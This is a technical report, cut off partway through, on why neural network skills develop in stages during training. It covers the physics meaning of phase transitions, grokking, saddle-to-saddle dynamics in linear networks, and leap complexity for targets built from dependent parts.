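# Phase transitions and stagewise development during neural network training

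## What it means for training to proceed in stages

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training updates the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Average performance often improves smoothly during training, but individual skills frequently develop abruptly. A network can make no visible progress on a task for thousands of updates and then master it within a few hundred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this contrast in language models, whose overall error falls steadily while their performance on many single tasks changes sharply.

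Researchers call such training stagewise, and they often call the quick changes between stages "phase transitions", a term from physics. The term now covers several different things, which require different evidence and support different predictions about what a network will do next.

### Weights, losses and checkpoints

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's outputs fit the examples. Gradient descent lowers it by computing the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

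w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, or training step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights follow a noisy path. A run on a small dataset passes over the data many times, and each pass is an epoch. Developers of large language models usually measure training in tokens, the words and word fragments they split text into.

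A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Almost everything known about stages comes from comparing checkpoints, and we can only guess what happened between them. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Comparing two runs that differ only in seed shows which events result from the training setup and which from chance. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss or score hardly changes.

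Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and usually a block that processes each position separately. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it assigns to earlier tokens. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8.

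### The physicist's phase transition

Water at normal pressure stays liquid as it warms and turns to steam at 100 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity varied from outside the system. Density is an order parameter, a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to neural networks and includes a condition that looser uses omit. Strictly speaking, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the order parameter normally changes smoothly, however steep the curve, and the jump or kink appears only in the limit.

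The sharpness comes from the system's size. Suppose the probability of finding the system at order parameter m is proportional to exp(−Λs(m)), where s is a smooth function and Λ grows with the size of the system. The system then sits near the lowest point of s. Suppose also that s has two equally wide valleys whose depths differ by 0.01. At Λ = 100 the deeper valley is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and at Λ = 10,000 it is about 10⁴³ times as probable. If changing the control parameter makes the other valley deeper, the most probable state of a very large system switches all at once. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

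In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. The standard example is s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, where u is positive and r depends on the control parameter. When r is positive, the minimum is at m = 0. When r is negative, there are two minima, at m = ±√(−r/u). A plot of either minimum against r is therefore continuous, with a kink at r = 0 and a steep initial rise as r becomes negative. A change that is fast but stays smooth even in the infinite limit is only a crossover.

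The type of transition affects how predictable it is. Near a second-order transition, the valley flattens and the order parameter fluctuates more and more, which gives a warning. A first-order transition can happen without this warning because the old valley can remain stable right up to the switch.

Lavie and colleagues found both first-order and second-order transitions when they trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token and varied the number of training examples. With standard softmax attention, where a head's attention weights sum to one, the loss fell abruptly at around 300 examples, a first-order transition. With linear attention, which drops that constraint, the layer went through a second-order transition to attending equally to all tokens, then moved gradually towards copying in a crossover.

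The control parameter in that result is the amount of data. Other strict results vary the regularization strength, which sets how heavily large weights are penalized. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that changing this strength produces a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in deeper networks. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a small linear network to convergence and then lowering the strength in steps of 0.01. The test error dropped sharply at two strengths, 0.42 and 0.36, and the network learned one more feature of the data at each drop.

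Training time fits the definition poorly. A physicist varies the temperature slowly and lets the material settle at each value, but a network in the middle of training has not settled. Researchers have still borrowed the vocabulary of physics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how training time, learning rate or model size came to stand in for temperature, and accuracy for magnetization.

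### Other changes that go by the same name

Critical points are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. At one type, the saddle point, some directions still lead downhill. Training nearly stops near a saddle and speeds up again once it has moved away. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) says that a dynamical transition occurs when a run is near one critical point at some time and near another later, without coming near a third in between.

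Chen and colleagues' toy network squeezes six features into two dimensions, and its critical points look like polygons. The plateaus in its training curves sat at the loss values of these polygons. Chen and colleagues also looked for phase transitions in the strict sense, with the number of training examples as the control parameter. For this they studied the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. The posterior favours the type of solution that minimizes roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L the solution's loss and λ a measure of its complexity. As n grows, low loss therefore matters more relative to simplicity. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 600, but gradient descent never made that move in their runs. They conclude that Bayesian transitions and transitions during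 training don't have to accompany each other, though they conjecture that the transitions seen in training do have Bayesian counterparts. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, argue for a closer tie, in which saddle points govern the phase transitions themselves.

An **S-shaped curve** is a plot of score against training steps that is flat, then steep, then flat again (for a loss, the same shape upside down). The term doesn't imply a particular cause. Leaving a saddle point can produce this shape, and so can any process in which progress on one part of a task speeds up progress on another.

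A score that counts each answer as either right or wrong can jump suddenly while the network improves steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which an underlying quantity grows smoothly but the benchmark measures only whether it exceeds a cut-off. The reported ability then goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

**Grokking** is generalization to unseen data that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. It is usually demonstrated with modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network soon answers the training pairs perfectly but stays near chance on the remaining pairs for a long time, until its accuracy on those rises steeply. According to Barez and colleagues, measurements inside the network show a more gradual change, with the general solution growing throughout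 the plateau alongside the memorized answers. The term therefore refers to the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in accuracy on unseen data, whether or not a phase transition also occurs. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow tasks of this type.

Some abrupt changes come from the training procedure and involve no new skill. The loss can spike and then recover when a step is too large for the local shape of the loss surface. It can also fall suddenly when the training schedule cuts the learning rate, because smaller steps let the weights settle into a valley they had been bouncing across.

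### Training time and model size

A claim that an ability appears suddenly also needs to specify the variable it is measured against. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) lists three along which an ability can seem to appear suddenly: training time, amount of data and model size. Much of the public debate about "emergent abilities" concerns model size. Each point on a plot of ability against model size is a different network, usually at the end of its training, so the curve doesn't show how any single network developed.

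Abruptness over training time can look like abruptness over model size, and vice versa. Suppose a large network learns a skill at step 20,000 and a small one learns it at step 40,000. At step 30,000 only the large network has the skill, so the skill appears to "emerge with scale", even though the small network learns it later. From here on, this report discusses abruptness over training time within one run, and considers model size mainly as a way of testing it.

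### Tests that tell them apart

| Kind of change | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase transition, strict sense | Repeat the experiment on larger and larger systems of the same family | The change narrows towards a jump or kink at one value of the control parameter |
| Dynamical transition | Measure the full gradient on the plateau; start a run closer to the suspected saddle | The gradient nearly vanishes; the plateau gets longer |
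| S-shaped curve | Save checkpoints more densely | A continuous slope fills the gap |
| Threshold jump | Rescore the same checkpoints with a continuous score | The jump disappears |
| Grokking | Plot training and held-out scores separately; change the size of the initial weights | The held-out score rises long after the training score; the delay changes or vanishes |
| Optimizer effect | Restart from a checkpoint before the change with another learning-rate schedule or data order | The change follows the schedule, or does not recur |

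One change can pass several of these tests. Leaving a saddle usually also produces an S-shaped curve, and a grokking curve may include a threshold effect if it plots accuracy.

The size test is the most demanding, and it has been applied to few claims about neural networks. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied it to modular addition. They kept the transformer fixed and enlarged the task by raising the modulus p, the divisor. Their control parameter was the share of all number pairs used for training, and their order parameter measured how far the network's internal activity had concentrated in a few directions. They trained 50 seeds for each combination of 13 moduli and 10 training shares. As p rose, the change became steeper. Curves of a statistic computed from the spread across seeds crossed near one point, at a training share of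 about 0.39, as a genuine transition requires. The peak in the fluctuations also kept growing with p, whereas in a crossover it would have leveled off. A follow-up with moduli up to 397 strengthened the case against the simple crossover model they used for comparison, but left open whether the transition is first-order or second-order.

This is good evidence, but Bi and colleagues measured the networks in their final state, so it shows how the outcome depends on the share of data. It does not show that the late rise in accuracy within a run, which made grokking famous, is itself a phase transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes that stronger claim, based on bursts in the gradients of networks of eight sizes. An exponent describing how the largest bursts grow with network size passes through 1 as generalization begins. Bi and colleagues would object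 to the choice of sizes, because in their view changing a network's width, depth or parameter count produces a different kind of system. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) takes a high input dimension as the analogue of a large system. Results of this type are hard to compare until researchers agree on which quantity to increase.

Barez and colleagues report that experimenters can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. Grokking's long delay therefore depends on the training setup and is not fixed by the task.

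The natural way to test for optimizer effects is a forked run, in which training continues several times from a single checkpoint with one factor changed. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025), an early change in the connections between neurons came sooner with a larger learning rate and did not depend on batch size. That does not by itself make it an optimizer effect, because larger steps cover the same path in fewer updates, so most learning events come sooner. An event that stays at step 50,000 because the schedule cuts the learning rate there is much more likely to be an optimizer effect.

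### One S-shaped curve and nothing else

Suppose a published plot shows a loss that stays near 3 for 40,000 steps, falls, and then stays near 2. No other measurement accompanies it. The curve fits

L(t) = 2 + 1/(1 + exp(k(t − 42,000))), with k = 0.002 per step.

The middle 80% of the fall takes 4.4/k, or about 2,200 steps. It looks abrupt on a plot of 200,000 steps and gradual on a plot of 5,000. With checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 45,000, the skill would be absent in the first and complete in the second. Denser checkpoints would show the fall and how long it takes, but would do little to establish whether it is a strict phase transition, since one in a finite network would also look smooth at that resolution.

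Loss is a continuous score, so a jump caused by a scoring threshold is unlikely. The drop could be grokking if the plot shows held-out loss and the training loss fell long before, but one curve can't show that. The learning-rate schedule is quick to check and might explain the drop. If the rate was cut at step 42,000, that would be the first cause to suspect, and a forked run without the cut would test it. If the schedule doesn't explain the drop, a nearly vanishing gradient at step 30,000 would suggest a saddle. Runs with different initial weights could then show whether the length of the plateau depends on where training starts.

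The plot supports only the description "S-shaped". Evidence for the strict reading would have to come from larger systems. The fall takes about 5% of the time needed to reach it, and that fraction would have to shrink towards zero as the system grew. Even that would not settle the question, because Lavie and colleagues point out that a true phase transition and a crossover can both have sharply defined timescales, so precise results on how long each stage of learning takes cannot distinguish them.

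### The dispute over the word

Most reported cases in realistic networks resemble that plot, which is the main complaint against the term "phase transition." Critics accept that steep curves are common but deny that anyone has shown them to be phase transitions in the sense the word suggests, where the lowest point of an energy-like function changes. They also doubt the best-known case in language models, the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Bi and colleagues argue that fitting an S-curve to a single training run is far from sufficient by the standards of statistical physics.

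Critics can point to many papers that use physics terms in ways that will mislead readers who know the physics. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts changes from one epoch to the next in how well a network separates its classes, calls each change a phase transition, and relates the total to final accuracy. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) sorts earlier work into transitions of "first-order" quantities (gradients) and "second-order" quantities (curvature).

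Defenders of the looser sense reply that it describes something worth knowing, regardless of what happens in an infinite limit. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, and do not assume that the shift is discontinuous. Their reason is that if a capability can appear within a small amount of further training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. If the tests come every 5,000 steps, a rise spread over 2,200 steps creates the same problem as a true discontinuity.

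Critics of the term "phase transition" have the stronger argument, and the choice of word matters. "Second-order" implies that fluctuations grow beforehand, and "first-order" implies that there may be no warning at all. The shape of a curve doesn't justify either inference. The practical point doesn't depend on the physics, though, and can be made with a plainer word.

A stage is a period in which a network keeps the same kind of solution, with faster change before and after it. A transition is the short period between two stages, whatever its cause. A plateau in the loss often marks a stage, but not always, since a network's internal solution may change while its loss stays flat. The term "phase transition" is best kept for its strict sense and for reporting the claims of those who use it.

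## Saddle-to-saddle learning in linear and shallow networks

Stagewise training is easiest to understand in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. Since a product of matrices is another matrix, extra layers don't let the network represent new functions, but they change how it learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training equations exactly for certain starting weights. The solutions show long plateaus followed by quick improvement.

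### The equation for one mode

A two-layer linear network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, then training with a squared-error loss depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. This matrix splits into modes, each of which pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs. A mode's singular value s measures how strongly its two patterns are associated. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weak one might separate two kinds of bird.

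Saxe and colleagues describe training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, written as a differential equation. They choose starting weights for which the modes don't interact. Each mode then involves only two numbers: w₁, the weight from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and w₂, the weight from there to its output pattern. The network's current strength for the mode is a = w₁w₂, and the error is ½(s − a)². Gradient flow gives

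dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much, however large the error is. The point w₁ = w₂ = 0 is a saddle, and the loss decreases from there when both weights increase together.

The difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training, so weights that start out equal ("balanced") remain equal. Then a = w₁², and the two equations combine into

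da/dt = 2a(s − a)

In a single-layer network, by contrast, each mode has a single weight that obeys dw/dt = s − w. Learning is therefore fastest at the start, and every mode takes equally long to learn.

### The wait and the rise

If a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

which reaches half its final value at t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The climb from 10% to 90% takes (ln 81)/2s, or about 2.2/s. The unit of time is one divided by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001 one unit is 1,000 steps.

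| Singular value s | Half-time for a₀ = 0.001 | Half-time for a₀ = 0.000001 | Climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

The network learns strong modes first. Making a₀ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the wait before the climb but does not change the length of the climb at all. The curve is always smooth, and it looks like a step only because the wait is long compared with the climb. This effect is fairly weak in a two-layer network, where a₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹ for the wait to be ten times as long as the climb.

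The starting strength also determines whether the loss plateaus between steps. With a₀ = 0.001, each climb begins about when the previous one ends, so the loss curve has shoulders but no real flat stretches. With a₀ = 0.000001, there are gaps between the climbs, and the summed squared error plateaus near 5 and then near 1 as it falls from 21.

Depth makes the steps much sharper relative to the plateaus before them. With three layers, the equation becomes da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). If s = 1 and all weights start at 0.01, a three-layer network reaches the halfway point at about t = 99 and a two-layer network at about t = 4.6. The climb takes about 2 units of time in both.

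Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, whose 1,000 output features followed a tree-like hierarchy. Linear networks with small random starting weights came close to the predicted curves, even though their modes interacted. A network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, also came close, though the authors warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

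### A path through several saddles

When a network has learned its two strongest modes and the rest are still near zero, it is close to another saddle. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that training from very small weights always passes through saddles of increasing rank, where rank is the number of modes in the network's overall matrix. In one experiment, a four-layer network had to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. Its loss curve had three plateaus, one for each saddle on the path.

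This order of learning affects the final solution. In another experiment, networks had to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Networks with small starting weights got close to zero test error because their training passed through low-rank solutions first. Networks with large starting weights fitted the known entries with nearly full-rank matrices and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for each one.

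Jacot and colleagues proved only the first part of the path, from the origin to a saddle of rank 1, and conjectured the rest. For networks deeper than three layers, they could guarantee this first part only with probability at least one half. Random starting weights almost never point in a direction that would trap the network, but after the first part the weights are no longer random, and the network might approach the next saddle along such a direction. In deep networks, the loss surface also has a different shape around the second saddle, so the argument used at the origin doesn't apply there.

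A full proof exists for a simpler architecture, the two-layer diagonal linear network. Each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, whose product is that coordinate's coefficient. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out every saddle and jump time in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. Their proof doesn't require whitened inputs, and its only condition on the data holds almost surely for data drawn from a continuous distribution.

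In their rule for the jumps, time is measured in units of ln(1/α), where α is the size of the starting weights. Each coordinate has a running total of the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that coordinate. Its coefficient stays at zero while the total lies strictly between −1 and 1, and can become nonzero only when the total reaches −1 or 1. A coordinate with a larger gradient gets there sooner, and strong modes come first in the mode equation for the same reason.

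When inputs are correlated, a later stage can remove something that an earlier stage learned, even in a linear model with a fixed dataset. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples, the two coefficients go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient has to return to zero before it turns negative, because its running total must move from 1 to −1.

### Why wide networks behave like narrow ones

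Other architectures produce similar staircases. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a common explanation in terms of units. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer.

Saddles in a wide network can come from the best solutions of narrower networks. When a one-unit network reaches its lowest possible loss, its gradient is zero. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged, and for many architectures the gradient is still zero. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a fixed point of the two-unit network, and of any wider one. In the wider network it is usually a saddle, because the extra units can lower the loss further.

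The second step is to find routes between these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In the same architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way. Each of these constraints defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight configurations that training never leaves if it starts there. On such a manifold, a wide network computes only what a narrower one could. A small push off a one-unit saddle can put the weights on a two-unit manifold, where training then leads to a two-unit fixed point.

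Random starting weights don't lie exactly on any of these manifolds, so the third step is to explain why training stays near them. It does so because some parts of the network grow much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen in two-layer networks.

In linear networks, the data cause the separation. Near the origin, a weight component along a mode with singular value s grows like e^(st). Suppose all components start at 0.000001 and the top two singular values are 4 and 2. When the strongest component reaches 1, the next is still about 0.001. All the units line up with the strongest mode and together act as a single unit.

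In other networks, a unit's output depends on the square of its own weights, and differences in the starting weights cause the separation. Linear self-attention (attention without the softmax) is an example, because it multiplies key weights by query weights. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, then at t = 49 the first has reached 1 while the second is still just below 0.02.

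"Simple" thus means something concrete for each architecture. Early solutions have low rank in linear networks, few convolutional kernels in convolutional networks and few active heads in self-attention. In networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, early solutions have few kinks.

The distinction between the two causes leads to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations:

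| Change or outcome | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Add more units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Make all singular values equal | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Use larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values are closer together in a bigger random sample. In their 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues add that separation driven by the data produces low-rank weights, while separation driven by the initialization produces sparse weights, with most units near zero.

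The first two steps are theorems that also cover deep networks. The third is partly heuristic, covers only two-layer networks, and has exceptions. A tanh network acts almost linearly near the origin, so its weights align at first, but aligned weights don't form an invariant manifold for tanh. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't expect such networks to move from saddle to saddle in general. A linear network with a single output doesn't do so either, because one unit is enough to fit any target it can represent. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether their list of fixed points is complete. If it were, the network at every plateau would be doing what a smaller network could do.

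Other targets cause a different kind of delay, in which a network must learn one part of a task before it can make progress on the next. "Leap complexity" measures this dependence.

### Random batches and silent changes

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise from random batches neither knocks a network off a saddle early nor changes the order in which it learns the modes. A six-layer linear network trained with this noise learned five modes in the same order as it did without noise, but took longer. Their formulas assume balanced weights and modes that don't mix, but the predictions held qualitatively in experiments where neither assumption was quite true.

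They also found that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. With noise-free labels, their formula puts the peak at 50% of the mode's final strength in a two-layer network and 60% in a four-layer one. The transition is well under way by then, so the peak can help predict when the network will finish learning a mode, but not when it will start.

In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) divide training that starts from small weights into two phases. In the first phase, the network's internal directions turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. The modes grow in the second phase, after a delay that lengthens with the logarithm of one over the initialization scale. The paper also shows that when the number of modes grows with the size of the network, the separate steps merge into one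 continuous descent.

### What remains unproved for deep nonlinear networks

For deep nonlinear networks, most of the firm results concern the escape from the first saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long this escape takes in networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. The time depends mainly on r, the number of layers that start with small weights, and on ε, the size of those weights. Total depth has little effect. The escape time is roughly constant for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. Making the small weights ten times smaller therefore makes the escape take ten times longer with three such layers and a hundred times longer with four.

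The escape time also shrinks in proportion to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After fixing one constant from a single MNIST run, they closely predicted the escape times of the other runs. But their theory doesn't cover targets with no linear correlation to the inputs, and it doesn't predict a staircase. When the target combined several features, all of them left the saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance.

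Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the fastest direction out of the first saddle. They prove that the later layers are close to rank 1 in this direction, while the first few may have higher rank. The guaranteed gap between a layer's largest singular value and the next grows like the fourth root of the layer's position, so going sixteen times deeper only doubles it. They conjecture that training then visits saddles of increasing "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can be factored.

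Kumar and Haupt (2025) prove in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that a network placed close enough to one of a class of later saddles stays near it for a long time, while its small weights remain small and settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle of the same type, but they could not prove this, and they call saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training in deeper networks an open problem. The evidence that deep nonlinear networks learn through a sequence of such steps is therefore experimental, supported by theory that covers single steps.

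### Large starting weights and realistic training

The main limit of the theory is that the staircase depends on how training starts. Without the assumption of balanced weights, the mode equation is

da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)

If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the strength a starts at zero, as it does at the saddle, but the factor in front is 1, so the network starts learning at once, without a plateau. With very large starting weights, the factor hardly changes during training, and a approaches s along a smooth exponential curve. Researchers call this the lazy regime, because the weights barely move relative to their starting size. Training from small weights, which change a great deal relative to their starting size, is called the rich or feature-learning regime.

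The same architecture can therefore learn in steps or smoothly on the same data. Corlouer and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that a network that groks starts in the lazy regime and later enters the rich regime.

Plateaus can also occur without small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, a starting point far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell immediately, and plateaus appeared afterwards. They suggest that the distance to such a manifold matters more than the size of the weights. Ordinary large random initializations are far from all such manifolds.

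It is harder to say where realistic training falls on this scale. For wide linear networks, Jacot and colleagues place the border at a starting-weight variance of one divided by the width. Plateaus get longer as networks get wider if the variance is below this value, and disappear if it is above. At the border, plateaus still appeared in their four-layer networks, but their length stayed roughly constant as width increased. The maximal update parametrization, a method for preserving feature learning in very wide networks, corresponds to this border. A network set up that way should show the influence of saddles without the clean, ever-longer plateaus that the theory describes.

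*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports experiments on a variety of models and datasets in which feature learning was strengthened by scaling down the final layer. When feature learning is strong, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops, sometimes with further steps afterward. These settings often gave the best performance when every batch was new data, so the regime has practical as well as theoretical interest. However, the experimenters chose these settings deliberately, so the results don't show that standard training runs use them.

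*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that the saddle-to-saddle picture applies mainly to early learning and to simple or low-dimensional settings, and that it is insufficient for complex networks, where noisy, high-dimensional effects mix with it or replace it. The evidence seems to support this view. Saddles fully explain the staircase in the loss for some linear networks and are a good candidate explanation wherever a network starts with small weights, but they remain a hypothesis to test for plateaus in large transformers.

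## Why tasks built from dependent parts are learned abruptly

Plateaus can also come from the task, when a network cannot detect some parts of the target until it has learned others. The mathematics resembles that of small starting weights, because in both cases the gradient contains a product of several small numbers.

### Products of weights

Suppose training has to bring a product of weights to 1. With two weights the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and with three it is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient flow then gives

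da/dt = b(1 − ab) for two factors, and da/dt = bc(1 − abc) for three

with matching equations for the other weights. As in the linear mode equation, each weight's speed depends on the others, so they all stay small together and then grow together.

If every weight starts at the same small value, early growth follows da/dt ≈ a with two factors and da/dt ≈ a² with three. From a start of 0.001, the wait is about 7 units of time with two factors and about 1,000 with three. The third factor lengthens the wait because it makes each weight's gradient a product of two small numbers, so the gradient starts at a millionth instead of a thousandth. Rawal and DeWeese's escape times for small weights differ in the same way between two and three layers.

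The same rule roughly predicts learning times in some nonlinear networks. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace a two-layer network with a simpler model that has one weight for each relevant input and one output weight for each term of the target. A target that is linear in one input involves a product of two weights, and a target such as z₁z₂ involves a product of three. Real networks took about as many steps to learn simple polynomials as the model predicted. They also matched its prediction that z₁z₂ takes √2 times as long to learn as a pure quadratic in one input. However, Turnbull and colleagues did not derive their model from the network by controlled approximations, and it predicts the loss less well for targets on which individual neurons specialize strongly.

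### Parts that give no signal on their own

Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and must predict the product of the first three, x₁x₂x₃. Whatever x₁ and x₂ are, the product is +1 half the time, so a network that has found only one or two of the three relevant inputs still can't predict better than chance.

Now let the target be x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. This target correlates with x₁ directly, so the network can find x₁ immediately. Once its neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ detectable, and x₃ then becomes detectable in the same way.

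The gradients for a single neuron show the difference. The table gives the leading term that separates each relevant input from the irrelevant ones early in training, omitting constants that depend on the activation function.

| Weight | Target x₁x₂x₃ | Target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

With d inputs, weights typically start at a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 here. For the single product, all three signals start at about 0.01 and stay weak until the weights have grown, so the loss has one long plateau and then one drop. For the sum, w₁ grows immediately, which strengthens the signal for w₂, and both then strengthen the signal for w₃. The network learns the terms one after another, with only a short plateau before each.

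### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this dependence into a number. Write the target as a sum of products of inputs, and put the products in some order. For each product, count the inputs that no earlier product contains. The leap complexity is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes that largest count smallest:

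Leap = min over orders of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

where Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th product. The sum above has leap 1, since each term adds one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture how long online SGD takes to learn such targets. Online SGD is gradient descent in which every step uses a fresh example. They also assume isotropic inputs, which here means independent inputs that are either ±1 or standard Gaussian, and a fixed number of relevant inputs. The conjectured number of steps is then of order d^max(leap − 1, 1), up to logarithmic factors. Each step computes a gradient in d dimensions, so total time is of order d^max(leap, 2). For d = 100 this gives:

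| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Adding the easy term x₁x₂ to the target x₁x₂x₃x₄ cuts the predicted number of steps from a million to a hundred. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, need about d⁴ examples with or without the easy term, because the number they need depends on the largest number of inputs in any one product.

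These are orders of magnitude, and the omitted constants can be large. Targets like the one in the first row are called staircase functions because each product adds one input to the previous product. With d = 50 and batches of 100 examples, Abbe and colleagues found that a two-layer network picked out the relevant inputs of this target in under 5,000 steps. They saw no saddles during training, so the loss curve of a staircase function need not have long plateaus.

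Long plateaus appeared when the leaps were larger. One target with d = 100 was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so its leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the four terms in order, taking roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. In another experiment, with the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, the plateaus became more prominent as d rose from 50 to 400.

Leap also matters for some methods other than neural networks. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) reports that these machines can learn the part of a target reachable by leaps of at most p, using slightly more than d^p examples. With p = 1, they can learn every term of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ except the last. This suggests that leap reflects a property of the task as well as of gradient descent.

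### The information exponent and the first plateau

A single-index target depends on its input x only through one hidden direction θ, so y = f(θ·x). Learning it mostly means finding θ. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) track m, the correlation between the network's current direction and θ. A random start in d dimensions gives an m of about 1/√d.

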